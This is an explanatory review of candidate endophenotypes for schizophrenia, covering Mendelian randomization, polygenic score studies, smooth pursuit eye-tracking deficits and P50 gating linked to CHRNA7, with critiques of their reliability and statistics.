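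Brain scans of people at genetic risk give a similar kind of protection, because medication cannot explain a pattern in people who do not take it. Chou, del Re and colleagues (2026), in *Brain patterns linked to neuropsychiatric genetic risk mirror those seen in disease*, divided 33,861 volunteers, very few of whom had schizophrenia, into those with high and low polygenic scores for it. They compared the differences between these groups with published differences between patients and controls. For the surface area of the cortex, the differences ran in the same direction in 94% of brain regions, although they were much smaller among the volunteers. But the regions with the largest differences in patients did not tend to have the largest differences in the volunteers (r = −0.16, not significant), so the agreement may reflect little more than a slightly smaller cortex overall. For thickness,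 the direction matched in fewer regions (76%), but the sizes of the differences correlated modestly (r = 0.38).

Researchers can compare the models without changing the trait by studying identical twins. Suppose the trait has a heritability of 50% and correlates 0.4 with a person's own liability. In the liability-index model, that correlation comes from genes, which identical twins share, so one twin's trait should also correlate 0.4 with the other twin's liability. In the mediational model, a twin's liability depends on that twin's own trait. If the twins resemble each other only because of their genes, their traits correlate 0.5, so one twin's trait should correlate only 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4) with the other's liability.

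The comparison can mislead if something other than genes affects both the trait and the disorder. A difficult birth, for example, might harm one twin's cognition and raise that twin's risk of schizophrenia. This would strengthen the correlation within one person but not across the pair, making a sign of risk look like a cause. Such studies also need many twins, who are hard to find when the disorder is rare or the trait is expensive to measure.

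Kendler, Neale and colleagues managed such a test for major depression, which is common, and neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions that a questionnaire can measure cheaply. They used data from female twins they had followed over time. Neuroticism reflected much of the genetic risk of depression, which made it a plausible mediator. But the model in which all of that risk passes through neuroticism did not fit the data, which Kendler and Neale called surprising. Partial mediation, in which only some of the risk passes through neuroticism, remains possible.

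### Mendelian randomization

Geneticists can now use Mendelian randomization to test whether a trait causes a disease without studying twins or giving a treatment. The method uses genetic variants as natural experiments. Each parent passes on one of two alleles at random, so inheriting an allele that lowers LDL cholesterol is like being randomly assigned to take a weak cholesterol drug for life. *Effects of Schizophrenia, Bipolar Disorder, and Depression on Cardiopulmonary and Abdominal Organ Structure* explains that the variants are also fixed before any disease begins, which reduces the risk of reverse causation.

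The calculation for one variant is a ratio:

effect of trait on disease = effect of variant on disease ÷ effect of variant on trait

If an allele lowers LDL cholesterol by 0.1 standard deviations and the log odds of heart disease by 0.05, the estimated effect of cholesterol is 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5 per standard deviation. This corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.65. With many variants, researchers average the ratios, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

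The result is a causal effect only under three assumptions: the variants affect the trait; no outside factor, such as ancestry, links the variants to the disease; and the variants affect the disease only through the trait.

LDL cholesterol passes this test. Variants in several different genes lower it by different mechanisms, and they reduce the risk of heart disease roughly in proportion to how much they lower LDL. It is unlikely that all of them have side effects of just the right size to produce this pattern. The genetic result also agrees with experiments, in which drugs that lower LDL cholesterol prevent heart attacks.

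C-reactive protein, which the liver releases during inflammation, seems to be a sign of risk for heart disease rather than a cause. People with high levels of the protein have more heart disease, but people who inherit variants of the C-reactive protein gene that raise its level do not have detectably more. Inflammation or other conditions probably raise both the protein level and the chance of heart disease. Inflammation itself could still be a cause, since the variants change the level of the protein and not the inflammation that triggers its release.

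Psychiatric endophenotypes are harder to test because of the third assumption. For C-reactive protein, researchers can use variants in the gene that codes for the protein, and they have good biological reason to think those variants act through the protein. No such gene exists for IQ or the size of the cortex. Researchers must instead use many variants whose functions are mostly unknown, and if the liability-index model is true, those variants violate the third assumption.

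Statistical checks can catch some violations. If the trait is a cause, every variant should give about the same ratio, apart from chance. One check, MR-Egger, allows the variants to have an average side effect on the disorder, but it assumes that the size of a variant's side effect is unrelated to the size of its effect on the trait. A biological pathway imagined by Kendler and Neale shows how this assumption could fail. The pathway runs through four steps, A to D, and then splits into one branch that leads to the trait and another that leads to the disorder. Any variant that acts on steps A to D will affect both in the same proportion, just as if the trait caused the disorder. Only variants that act on the trait's own branch would show that it doesn't, because they would change the trait but not the disorder.

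### Cognition, brain structure and schizophrenia

Cognition is the endophenotype most studied as a possible cause of schizophrenia. Patients score one to two standard deviations below healthy people on many cognitive tests, and the impairment can appear years before psychosis. This early onset suggests that poor cognition may be a cause, but the impairment could also be the first sign of an illness already under way.

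Watson and colleagues used Mendelian randomization to test for effects between IQ and schizophrenia in both directions. Variants associated with a higher IQ were associated with lower odds of schizophrenia (odds ratio 0.62), and variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia were associated with a slightly lower IQ (β = −0.04). Most of the alternative methods agreed, but MR-Egger gave no significant result in either direction. That could be because MR-Egger is less sensitive, and a separate test showed no sign that the variants' effects through other pathways skewed the results on average. A greater concern is that estimates from different variants varied much more than chance would explain, as they would if the variants acted through several pathways. Watson and colleagues advised readers to treat their results as showing the direction of genetic influence, not strict causation.

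They also divided the common-variant risk of schizophrenia into a part it shares with bipolar disorder, which made up 46% of the genetic variance, and a part specific to schizophrenia. A higher IQ appeared to protect against the specific part, with an odds ratio of 0.53, but had no significant effect on the shared part. Years of education had a genetic correlation of −0.06 with the specific part and 0.11 with the shared part, but almost zero with schizophrenia as a whole. If this division is real, low cognitive ability may help cause one form of the illness and not another, which would support Gottesman and Gould's suspicion that the diagnosis mixes different conditions.

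Chou and colleagues estimated that each standard deviation of additional cortical surface area lowers the odds of schizophrenia by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.91). They found a weaker effect in the reverse direction. They concluded that brain structure may be part of the causal pathway, and other versions of the analysis supported the estimate. However, one reverse result is a reason for caution, because it also linked genetic liability to schizophrenia with a smaller intracranial volume, the space inside the skull. That space nearly reaches its adult size before schizophrenia usually begins, so the illness can hardly have shrunk it. More likely, some risk variants affect head growth directly, in which case they may also affect the cortex directly.

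*Causal effect heterogeneity estimation using summary statistics* (2026) started with 49 brain-imaging measures that have significant genetic correlations with schizophrenia, and found a significant effect on the risk of schizophrenia for only one. Some real effects may have missed the strict threshold, but the result suggests that a brain measure can often share genes with the disorder without good evidence that it is a cause.

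The evidence that schizophrenia lowers cognitive ability has the same weakness as the evidence for causation in the reverse direction. *Causal Impacts of Psychiatric Disorders on Cognition* (2025) reports an effect on cognitive performance of −0.053 (95% confidence interval −0.071 to −0.035). This is close to Watson and colleagues' figure, but MR-Egger again gave no significant result. Genetic studies of cognition include few people with schizophrenia, so the estimate may largely reflect how the risk variants affect cognition in healthy people.

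### What polygenic scores predict

Polygenic scores for schizophrenia can directly test full mediation. If all of the genetic risk passes through a trait, the score's correlation with liability to the disorder equals its correlation with the trait multiplied by β. Since β is less than 1, the score must explain more of the variance in the true trait than in liability. If the trait is measured with error, the share of variance explained in the measured trait equals the share for the true trait multiplied by the measure's reliability.

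Harper, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Using multivariate endophenotypes to identify psychophysiological mechanisms associated with polygenic scores*, combined 11 measures of brain waves and eye movements from 4,893 twins and parents in Minnesota into four components. An earlier study of the same group had found no significant association between a schizophrenia score and any single measure. With a newer score, a higher genetic risk of schizophrenia was associated with a weaker P300-related component, but the score explained only 0.12% of the variance. The genome-wide study that supplied the score's weights had reported that the score explained 5.7% of liability to schizophrenia. If the component fully mediated that effect, the score should explain at least 5.7% of the true component, or 1.7% of a measurement with a reliability of only 0.30, which is about 14 times the observed figure.

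Even this small association is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the standardized effect ran from −0.059 to −0.003 and Harper and colleagues tested 20 combinations of scores and components. But the result is strong evidence against full mediation, because even the most extreme value in the interval would correspond to only 0.35% of the variance.

Studies of patients and their families have also found weak associations. Ranlund, Calafato and colleagues (2017), in *A polygenic risk score analysis of psychosis endophenotypes*, studied 4,242 patients, unaffected relatives and controls, though not everyone took every test. The polygenic score for schizophrenia explained 0.2% of the variance in block design, a test in which people copy patterns with coloured blocks. It explained 0.4% of the variance in the volume of the brain's fluid-filled lateral ventricles, but this association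 was not significant. The associations with the P300 and memory tests were not significant either.

Engen, Lyngstad and colleagues (2020), in *Polygenic scores for schizophrenia and general cognitive ability*, found no significant association between the schizophrenia score and any of eight cognitive measures in 731 patients and 851 controls. This does not contradict Ranlund and colleagues, because a study needs about 3,900 people for an 80% chance of detecting a score that explains 0.2% of the variance at P < 0.05. Watson and colleagues did find a clear association with reasoning ability in 47,307 people from the UK Biobank. A schizophrenia score one standard deviation higher went with 0.16 fewer correct answers on a 13-question test, and the score explained roughly 0.6% of the variance.

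These figures may be so low because a whole-genome score includes many variants unrelated to the trait. Wang and colleagues therefore built separate scores from sets of genes with known roles in the brain. They tested 758 scores, for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, against seven endophenotypes, and one association passed their main threshold. A schizophrenia score limited to genes that help divide the embryo's forebrain into regions explained 3.2% of the variance in the height of the P300, compared with 1.5% to 1.9% for the whole-genome scores.

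The finding would be valuable if it were confirmed, because it connects an endophenotype to a specific stage of brain development. But only 510 people had P300 data. The main significance threshold corrected for the number of scores but not for the seven endophenotypes, so the chance of at least one false positive was about 30% if the tests were independent. The association did not pass the stricter threshold that corrected for both, and Wang and colleagues called for replication.

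Full mediation by any of these traits now looks very unlikely, but cognition may still be a partial mediator. *Polygenic Risk Scores Shed Light on the Relationship between Schizophrenia and Cognitive Functioning*, a review and meta-analysis, describes the best-known estimate, which Toulopoulou and colleagues made by fitting causal models to data on cognition and schizophrenia. Their polygenic score explained about 8% of the variation in risk, and cognition appeared to mediate a third of this (2.7 percentage points). They estimated that cognition also mediates about a third of the overall genetic risk.

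These models can estimate how much risk follows each causal path, but the estimates depend on whether the researchers have specified the right paths. Genetic correlations allow a rough comparison that does not depend on the direction of cause. If the other genes behind schizophrenia are unrelated to IQ, the squared genetic correlation is the share of schizophrenia's genetic variance that IQ could account for. The correlation of −0.22 from common variants gives about 5%. Ranlund and colleagues cite an earlier twin study by Toulopoulou's group that found a correlation of −0.75, which gives 56%.

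Several things could explain such a large gap. Twin studies capture the effects of rare variants, which studies of common variants miss. Twin studies are also much smaller, so their estimates are less precise. If researchers test patients after they fall ill, any damage the illness does to cognition will make the overlap look larger. A population-based twin study that Engen and colleagues cite avoided this problem by using measures of cognition from before the illness, and found that psychosis and cognition shared only 7% of their genetic variance. Some of that overlap may come from genes that affect cognition and psychosis separately, in which case cognition would mediate less than 7% of the genetic risk.

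## Smooth pursuit eye tracking in schizophrenia

Impaired smooth pursuit eye tracking is the oldest candidate endophenotype for schizophrenia, and for a time some researchers thought a single gene might explain the impairment. Psychiatrists first noticed it in 1908. By the 1990s, researchers had found it in patients' healthy relatives and used it to search for a gene.

### What the task measures

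In a smooth pursuit test, a person watches a dot move slowly across a screen while a camera records the eyes. The eyes have to keep the dot's image on the fovea, the small part of the retina with the sharpest vision. Researchers measure how well they keep up by calculating the gain:

gain = eye speed ÷ target speed

Gain is eye speed divided by target speed, so a perfect match gives a gain of 1. Lencer, Mills and colleagues (2017), in *Genome-wide association studies of smooth pursuit and antisaccade eye movements*, used a dot that moved at 18.7 degrees per second. The average gain was 0.93 in healthy people and 0.86 in patients with psychosis. At a gain of 0.86, the eyes fall behind by about 2.6 degrees every second, and the person has to make up the distance with fast eye jumps called catch-up saccades.

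Gain describes how well people maintain pursuit once it is under way. Researchers measure the start of pursuit separately, by how fast the eyes accelerate in the first tenth of a second of movement. Visual information takes about that long to reach the brainstem, so the eyes get no feedback about their own errors during this time, and their acceleration depends on the brain's initial estimate of the dot's speed. To stop a saccade from spoiling the measurement, researchers make the dot jump to one side and then slide back through the centre, which it reaches in less than 200 milliseconds, before a saccade would normally begin.

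Early studies rated the tracking in a whole recording as good or bad, or counted all the saccades. These global scores pick out patients well but do not show what is wrong. As Levy, Sereno and colleagues (2010) explain in *Eye Tracking Dysfunction in Schizophrenia*, low gain with many catch-up saccades suggests that pursuit is faulty and the saccades are compensating, whereas normal gain with frequent unwanted saccades suggests that pursuit is working but the brain is failing to suppress saccades.

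Smooth pursuit depends on many parts of the brain. Two neighbouring regions, the middle temporal and medial superior temporal areas, process motion. The frontal eye fields adjust the gain, and nuclei in the brainstem control the eye muscles. The thalamus, the cerebellum and the balance system are also involved. Levy and colleagues concluded that the deficit in schizophrenia involves both the frontal eye fields and the motion areas. The trait was supposed to be more elementary than a diagnosis, yet it depends on all of these parts, and poor tracking alone does not show which one is at fault.

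### From 1908 to Holzman's families

The 1908 study was a collaboration between Allen Diefendorf, a psychiatrist, and Raymond Dodge, an experimental psychologist who had developed a way to photograph eye movements. They chose simple eye-movement tasks because everyone is practised at moving their eyes, so chronically ill patients would not fail just because the test was strange or difficult. They compared patients with dementia praecox, as psychiatrists then called schizophrenia, with patients who had manic-depressive psychosis, epilepsy or neurosyphilis. Poor tracking was so much more typical of dementia praecox that Diefendorf and Dodge named it "praecox pursuit".

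Only two studies followed this up in the next six decades, according to Levy and colleagues. Both confirmed that patients with schizophrenia tracked poorly, but they also found that manic-depressive patients tracked poorly during acute illness and normally after recovery. The manic-depressive patients' poor tracking may have come from barbiturates rather than the illness itself. Doctors at the time gave these drugs to agitated patients and stopped them when the patients improved, and researchers later discovered that barbiturates impair pursuit.

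Philip Holzman and his colleagues rediscovered the deficit by accident in the early 1970s. They were testing the balance system, which earlier researchers had thought was underactive in schizophrenia, and the routine tests included smooth pursuit. The balance reflex was normal, but pursuit was abnormal in the patients and in many of their healthy parents, siblings and children. Other groups published more than 80 replications in patients within 20 years. Holzman's group also studied twin pairs in which only one twin had schizophrenia, and found an elevated rate of poor tracking in the healthy twins too.

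In their 2003 summary of the literature, Gottesman and Gould reported smooth pursuit deficits in 40% to 80% of patients with schizophrenia, 25% to 45% of their first-degree relatives, and fewer than 10% of healthy comparison subjects.

### How large the deficit is

The ranges depend on what researchers count as abnormal. Two meta-analyses from 2008 are clearer because they report the average difference for each measure. O'Driscoll and Callahan covered patients, and Calkins, Iacono and Ones covered first-degree relatives. The table shows their results as differences from healthy people, in standard deviations. The figures are taken from *Eye movement dysfunction* (2020), a summary by the Australian research institute NeuRA.

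| Measure | Patients | First-degree relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Global "good or bad" ratings | 1.55 | not listed separately |
| Maintenance gain | −0.87 | −0.42 |
| Gain at the start of pursuit | −0.45 | not listed |
| Catch-up saccade rate | 0.47 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Anticipatory saccades (large jumps ahead of the dot) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Leading saccades (jumps ahead of any size) | 1.31 | not listed |

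The estimate for leading saccades is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 2.11. The evidence is best for maintenance gain, with 42 studies of patients and 26 of relatives.

These averages cast doubt on whether the higher figures in the 2003 ranges apply to gain. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, and that 10% of healthy people fall below the cut-off. A difference of 0.87 standard deviations would then put about 34% of patients below it, and a difference of 0.42 would put about 19% of relatives below it. Patients' scores vary more than healthy people's, which would raise their figure a little. With the global ratings, by contrast, about 61% of patients would fail, well inside the 40% to 80% range. The ratings also produced larger differences than numerical scores did in relatives. They may capture several faults at once,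 but they depend more on the rater's judgement.

### The latent-trait model

Poor tracking was much more common than schizophrenia among patients' relatives. Holzman and the statistician Steven Matthysse explained this with a latent trait, an unobserved condition of the nervous system produced by a single dominant gene. A person with the trait may develop the eye-tracking deficit, schizophrenia, both or neither. This is a liability-index model with one gene in place of many, in which poor tracking is a sign of risk rather than a cause.

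Because the gene is dominant, about half of a carrier's siblings and children should carry it. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of carriers track poorly, that 12% develop schizophrenia, and that nobody develops schizophrenia without the gene. Among patients' first-degree relatives, about 35% would then track poorly and 6% would have schizophrenia. If 1% of the general population has schizophrenia, about 8% would have to be carriers and about 6% would track poorly. These figures agree with the observed rates.

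The model also predicted that at least one parent of every patient should carry the gene, so poor tracking and schizophrenia would run through the same side of the family, often in different people. For example, a healthy mother who tracks poorly could have a son with schizophrenia who tracks normally. A patient's healthy identical twin should pass on the risk to children as often as the patient does. If one gene matters this much, tracking scores should also tend to fall into two groups, one for carriers and one for non-carriers. *SPEM dysfunction and general schizotypy as measured by the SSQ* reports some support for this last prediction, in that Grove and colleagues found evidence that a single major gene accounted for much of the variation in tracking performance.

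The rates of schizophrenia in twins are a serious problem for the model. Every identical twin of a carrier is also a carrier, so with the figures above 12% of patients' identical twins should have schizophrenia. The observed rate is about 33%. Raising the risk for carriers to 33% would fix this, but then about 17% of fraternal twins should be ill, and the observed rate is only 7%. A dominant gene can make identical twins roughly twice as likely as fraternal twins to share the illness, but the observed ratio is nearly five to one. Adding other genes that affect which carriers fall ill could explain this, but the model would then lose the simplicity that made it attractive. The model might still be right about eye tracking even if it is wrong about schizophrenia.

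If the model were right, eye tracking would help geneticists greatly. In the example, a diagnosis identifies 12% of carriers and an eye-tracking test identifies 70%. Cardiologists had gained the same kind of advantage from the QT interval.

### The search for genes

Arolt and colleagues tried this approach in the 1990s in families with several cases of schizophrenia. They reported linkage between poor pursuit and markers on the short arm of chromosome 6, at 6p21–23. Gottesman and Gould listed the region among those suspected in schizophrenia but said the eye-tracking result needed replication. No clear replication followed, and researchers moved on to testing candidate genes. Lencer and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the early reports were still unconfirmed.

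Lencer and colleagues ran their own genome-wide study with data from the Bipolar-Schizophrenia Network on Intermediate Phenotypes (B-SNIP), a consortium that takes laboratory measurements from people with psychosis. The sample was 849 people: 230 with schizophrenia, 155 with schizoaffective disorder (which combines psychosis with episodes of mood disorder), 206 with psychotic bipolar disorder and 258 healthy controls. The study tested about 4.4 million variants for association with initial acceleration, maintenance gain and errors in the antisaccade task, in which people must look away from a target that suddenly appears. An error is a glance towards the target. The significance threshold was 1 × 10⁻⁸, somewhat stricter than usual.

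| Measure | Significant in the whole sample | Significant only within one ancestry group |
|---|---|---|
| Initial acceleration | *IPO8* | *PCDH12* (African), *CYB5R3* (European) |
| Maintenance gain | none | none |
| Antisaccade errors | none | a region of chromosome 7 (African) |

Maintenance gain, the best known of the measures, had no significant association, although a variant in *SH3GL2* (P = 3.2 × 10⁻⁸) would have passed the conventional threshold. Its strongest signals in the whole sample were on chromosomes 2 and 9, not in the earlier chromosome 6 region. There was a weaker signal in that region, near the gene *NRSN1*, but it was for initial acceleration and only in the 300 participants of African ancestry. This is too little evidence to revive the chromosome 6 claim, but the lack of stronger association does not quite refute it, since a rare mutation in a few families could produce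 linkage there without any association in unrelated people.

There are reasons to doubt the *IPO8* result, despite its very low P-value of 7.8 × 10⁻¹¹. In a sample of 849, that P-value implies the variant explains about 5% of the variation in initial acceleration, five times as much as the nicotine-receptor variant explains for smoking. The variant is uncommon and has so far been found only in people of African ancestry, so a few carriers with unusual scores could have produced the result. The *IPO8* and *PCDH12* variants also have identical P-values among participants of African ancestry, as they would if the same people carried both. Lencer and colleagues said their sample was small for a genome-wide study and that the associations with less common variants needed replication.

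Polygenic scores can test for a genetic link between eye tracking and schizophrenia without identifying any single variant. Coors, Imtiaz and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic risk scores for schizophrenia are associated with oculomotor endophenotypes*, tested 2,956 Bonn residents without a psychosis diagnosis. The schizophrenia scores were not associated with the rate of saccades during pursuit. In two of the five versions of the score, people with higher genetic risk had slightly better maintenance gain, the opposite of the expected result, which Coors and colleagues thought might be a false positive. In three of the five versions, higher scores were associated with more antisaccade errors. No score in their main analysis explained more than 0.22% of the variation in any eye-movement measure.

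The family studies would lead one to expect more. Relatives' average deficit in gain is about half the patients' (0.42 against 0.87), which is what shared genes alone would produce. If genes do account for all of it, the correlation between gain and liability to schizophrenia is 0.87 ÷ 2.67, or about 0.33 ignoring the sign, because the average patient's liability is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Coors and colleagues cite a figure of 6% for the liability that one of their scores explains. With a heritability of 80%, the score's expected correlation with gain is

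√0.06 × 0.33 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.10

which means that the score should explain about 1% of the variation. A study of 2,956 people would almost certainly detect that. The calculation assumes that the common variants in the score affect pursuit in proportion to their effect on schizophrenia, and they may not. Coors and colleagues suggested that rare variants, which the scores leave out, account for more of the overlap. The family studies may also exaggerate the relatives' deficit. Researchers often choose exceptionally healthy controls, and B-SNIP, for example, excluded anyone with recurrent depression or a close relative with psychosis.

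### The trait against the five criteria

The association with illness is beyond reasonable doubt, but it is not specific to schizophrenia. *Eye movement dysfunctions in psychiatric patients*, an older review by Lipton, Levy and colleagues, reported the deficit in psychoses that involve mania or depression, though less often than in schizophrenia. In the B-SNIP data in *Evidence from comprehensive independent validation studies for smooth pursuit dysfunction* (Meyhoefer, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024), the average gain was 0.84 in schizophrenia, 0.86 in psychotic bipolar disorder and 0.93 in controls. Psychosis may matter more than diagnosis. In another of their samples, the gain was 0.81 in bipolar patients with a history of psychosis, 0.87 in those without one and 0.91 in controls, though these groups had only 49, 36 and 71 people.

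Tracking is also moderately heritable. *Genome-wide Association Analysis of Eye Movement Dysfunction in Schizophrenia* gives heritability estimates from family data of between 0.4 and 0.6 for pursuit and antisaccade tasks.

State independence is harder to judge, because drugs and attention both affect pursuit. Antipsychotics probably do not explain the deficit. *Schizophrenia and Orthoptic Conditions*, a literature review, reports low gain in unmedicated and first-episode patients, and Meyhoefer and colleagues found almost no correlation between tracking and medication dose. Nicotine, however, improved gain in patients but not in healthy people in a study cited in *EMDR Effects on Pursuit Eye Movements*, so a patient's score may depend on when they last smoked. *Using Smooth Pursuit Calibration for Difficult-to-Calibrate Participants* notes that people also track much better if they have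 to read a changing letter on the target. Lipton and colleagues did not think simple inattention could account for the deficit in schizophrenia, but it could well add to it. Repeated tests give fairly stable results, so pursuit mostly meets the criterion under standard conditions. But one study in the orthoptic review found no significant deficit when patients followed a spot spontaneously, perhaps because they could move their heads, which a chin rest prevents in the laboratory.

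The evidence for co-segregation is weaker. On the 2003 figures, 20% to 60% of patients track normally, while many of their healthy relatives do not. The latent-trait model could accommodate this, but without a confirmed gene nobody can check whether normal and poor trackers in the same family carry the same risk.

Whether unaffected relatives show impaired pursuit depends on the measure. The meta-analysis supports a difference in relatives for maintenance gain and anticipatory saccades, but not for catch-up saccades, even though patients make more of them. B-SNIP researchers, however, found impaired initial acceleration in both patients and relatives, and impaired maintenance mostly in patients. Most genetic studies had used maintenance, which on this evidence is the poorer endophenotype.

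### Recent uses

Meyhoefer and colleagues used pursuit to classify individuals rather than to find genes. They trained a machine-learning program on the tracking scores of 674 people with psychosis and 305 controls. It correctly classified 53% of the patients and 75% of the controls, an average of 64%, and did about as well (65%) in a new sample of 1,019 people, some of whom lacked usable data. Earlier studies had reported accuracies of 80% to 90% for eye-movement scores, but small samples tend to inflate such figures.

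An accuracy of 64% is far too low for screening. If ten of 1,000 people had psychosis, the program would identify about five of them and wrongly flag nearly 250 others. It may be more useful for distinguishing groups of patients. It classified 68% of bipolar patients with psychosis as psychotic, but only 39% of those without, close to the 37% of controls it misclassified in the same sample. It also flagged eight of 19 people at high clinical risk of psychosis, but only two of 11 who had recently developed it. These groups are too small to show whether the program would predict illness.

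Other researchers want a cheap test for the clinic. *Assessing Smooth Pursuit Eye Movements Using Eye-Tracking Technology in Patients with Schizophrenia*, a pilot study of patients under treatment, compared the path of the gaze with the path of the target and found significant differences between patients and healthy people. It proposes using these measurements to follow patients over time. For that purpose, the measurements would have to change as a patient gets better or worse, whereas an endophenotype should stay much the same.

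## P50 gating, the CHRNA7 gene and the alpha-7 drugs

Eye-tracking research never produced a confirmed gene for schizophrenia. Research on another candidate endophenotype, P50 suppression, went further, leading to a specific gene, *CHRNA7*, and then to drugs for the receptor it encodes. Gottesman and Gould had hoped endophenotypes would lead to genes and treatments in this way. The drugs did well in several early trials but failed in later ones. The large trials did not use P50 as an endpoint, so it is hard to tell which step went wrong.

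### The paired-click test

In the P50 test, a person hears pairs of clicks, with half a second between clicks and several seconds between pairs. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a small positive wave about 50 milliseconds after each click. In most healthy people the second wave is much smaller than the first. Researchers call this gating, and usually explain it as the brain filtering out a repeated sound. Patients with schizophrenia often report trouble filtering out what is going on around them, so weak gating seemed a plausible part of the illness.

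The wave is only a few microvolts (millionths of a volt) high, and the brain's other electrical activity hides it in any single recording. Researchers therefore average the responses to many pairs. The trial in *A randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of tropisetron in patients with schizophrenia*, for example, used 120 pairs at ten-second intervals, which takes 20 minutes. Researchers then divide one average by the other:

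P50 ratio = response to the second click ÷ response to the first click

If the responses are 4 microvolts and 1 microvolt, the ratio is 0.25. Researchers usually count a ratio below 0.5 as normal, according to *Neurophysiology in psychosis*.

The difference between patients and healthy people can look very large. Leonard, Gault and colleagues (2002), in *Association of Promoter Variants in the α7 Nicotinic Acetylcholine Receptor Subunit Gene*, reported an average ratio of 0.22 in 151 healthy people and 0.92 in 38 adults with schizophrenia. NeuRA (2013) gives a pooled difference of 1.56 standard deviations, about the same as for global ratings of eye tracking, but the pooled studies differ by more than chance would explain. People with bipolar disorder also have raised ratios on average, so weak gating is not specific to schizophrenia.

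### Dividing one noisy number by another

A ratio of two small, noisy measurements describes one person poorly. Suppose each averaged response can be off by up to 1 microvolt in either direction. Someone with true responses of 4 and 1 microvolts could score anything from 0 (0 ÷ 5) to 0.67 (2 ÷ 3), and could pass the test one day and fail it the next. Someone with responses half as large, 2 and 0.5, has the same true ratio of 0.25 but could score as high as 1.5 (1.5 ÷ 1).

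The errors are also lopsided, because the ratio has no upper limit and normally cannot fall below zero. In *P50 sensory gating ratios in schizophrenics and controls*, Patterson, Hetrick and colleagues (2008) list a 1994 study in which ten patients had an average ratio of 1.25 and individual ratios from 0.25 to 7.60. Without the patient who scored 7.60, the average would have been 0.54.

Patients may be especially prone to such errors because their first responses are often small. A small first response can also raise the ratio even if the second response is normal. *Poor P50 Suppression Among Schizophrenia Patients and Their First-Degree Biological Relatives* found smaller responses to the first click in 44 patients than in healthy people. For what appears to be the same study, Patterson and colleagues list average first responses of 3.4 microvolts in patients and 4.2 in controls, with ratios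 of 0.59 and 0.30. The second responses were therefore roughly 2.0 and 1.3 microvolts, so the patients' high ratio came from both a weaker first response and a stronger second one.

There is a further problem even when the first response is large. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio is the difference between the two responses. Both depend on stable features of the person, such as the thickness of the skull, which cancel out in the subtraction. The random errors do not cancel. If both log responses vary equally, each has reliability r, and the correlation between them is c, then

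reliability of the ratio = (r − c) / (1 − c)

With a respectable reliability of 0.7 for each response and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the reliability of the ratio is only 0.4.

Fuerst, Gallinat and Boutros (2007), in *Range of sensory gating values and test-retest reliability in normal subjects*, tested 30 healthy people twice and found no significant correlation between their two P50 ratios, which in a sample that size means a correlation below about 0.36. Ratios for later waves, which peak about 100 and 200 milliseconds after a click, were more reliable (0.50 and 0.64). Subtracting the second P50 response from the first, instead of dividing, gave a reliability of 0.61. But people with large responses to all clicks also tend to have large differences, so some of this reliability may have little to do with gating.

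Kendler and Neale pointed out that low reliability also limits heritability. Gottesman and Gould cited twin studies that suggested a genetic influence on P50 suppression. But if the true reliability of the ratio is 0.36, its heritability cannot exceed 36%, and a geneticist who sorts relatives into good and poor gaters from one session will misclassify many of them.

### Disagreement between laboratories

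The average difference between patients and controls is nevertheless almost always in the same direction. Patterson and colleagues collected 84 studies and found that controls had the lower average ratio in 45 of 46 comparisons, 35 of them significant. But the ratios varied widely. One group of healthy people averaged 0.09 and another 0.73, while one group of patients averaged 0.48, which would count as normal gating by the usual rule. In data from three American universities, about 40% of healthy people had ratios within one standard deviation below the average for patients in the literature.

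Some of this variation comes from technique. Patterson and colleagues found that the ratio depended on how researchers filtered the signal and treated an earlier wave, the P30, as well as on sex and age. The Denver laboratory where Robert Freedman and Sherry Leonard worked often reported ratios of about 0.2 or lower in healthy people, so its patients differed more clearly from healthy people than patients at other laboratories did.

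Using a common procedure seems to help sites get consistent results. *Inhibition of the P50 cerebral evoked response* describes a multisite study that included 429 first-degree relatives of patients and 333 controls. The deficit in patients was highly significant and did not differ between sites, and nearly 40% of the relatives had a similar deficit.

Two smaller studies found no deficit. de Wilde, Bour and colleagues, in *Failure to find P50 suppression deficits in young first-episode patients with schizophrenia*, compared 53 patients and 27 of their healthy siblings with 28 controls. A study of that size would almost certainly have detected a true difference of 1.56 standard deviations between patients and controls. *Normal P50 Gating in Unmedicated Schizophrenia Outpatients* also found normal gating, which raises the possibility that medication causes the deficit. Medication is unlikely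 to be the whole explanation, because the Denver group's first study, in 1982, found an average ratio of 0.90 in 13 unmedicated men. Perhaps the deficit develops over the course of the illness, or only some patients have it. In either case, P50 suppression would meet the criteria for an endophenotype less well than the average difference suggests.

### The link to chromosome 15

The Denver group suspected nicotinic receptors before they had any genetic evidence. These receptors normally respond to acetylcholine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, but nicotine activates them too. Each is a ring of five protein subunits, and in the alpha-7 receptor all five are copies of the one that *CHRNA7* codes for. In 1993 a preliminary analysis of the P50 deficit in families gave a hint of linkage at 15q14, on the long arm of chromosome 15. A year later, another group mapped *CHRNA7* to the same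 place.

*Linkage of a neurophysiological deficit in schizophrenia to a chromosome 15 locus* (Freedman, Coon and colleagues, 1997) was the main study and covered nine families, each with several ill members. In these families the P50 deficit seemed to follow a dominant pattern, with about half the members affected whether or not they had schizophrenia. The deficit had a LOD score of 5.3 with the marker D15S1360, or odds of about 200,000 to one in favour of linkage. Schizophrenia itself had a LOD score of only 1.33 with the same marker, or odds of about 21 to one. Researchers later found that the marker lies inside *CHRNA7*.

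This was the best evidence so far that an endophenotype could find what a diagnosis could not. Part of the advantage was that the P50 analysis could count healthy relatives with the deficit, while the schizophrenia analysis counted only ill relatives. Cardiologists had similarly used relatives who had a long QT interval but had never fainted. This is a legitimate benefit of an endophenotype, and it does not depend on fewer genes influencing the trait than the disorder.

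But the result is hard to reconcile with the reliability figures. In the best fit, the marker and the supposed gene for poor gating were always inherited together, but random errors in classifying relatives should have made them appear to separate in some cases. The model could explain a few such cases as incomplete inheritance of the trait. The Denver recordings may also have been more reliable than those of other laboratories, or the group may have been lucky in its nine families.

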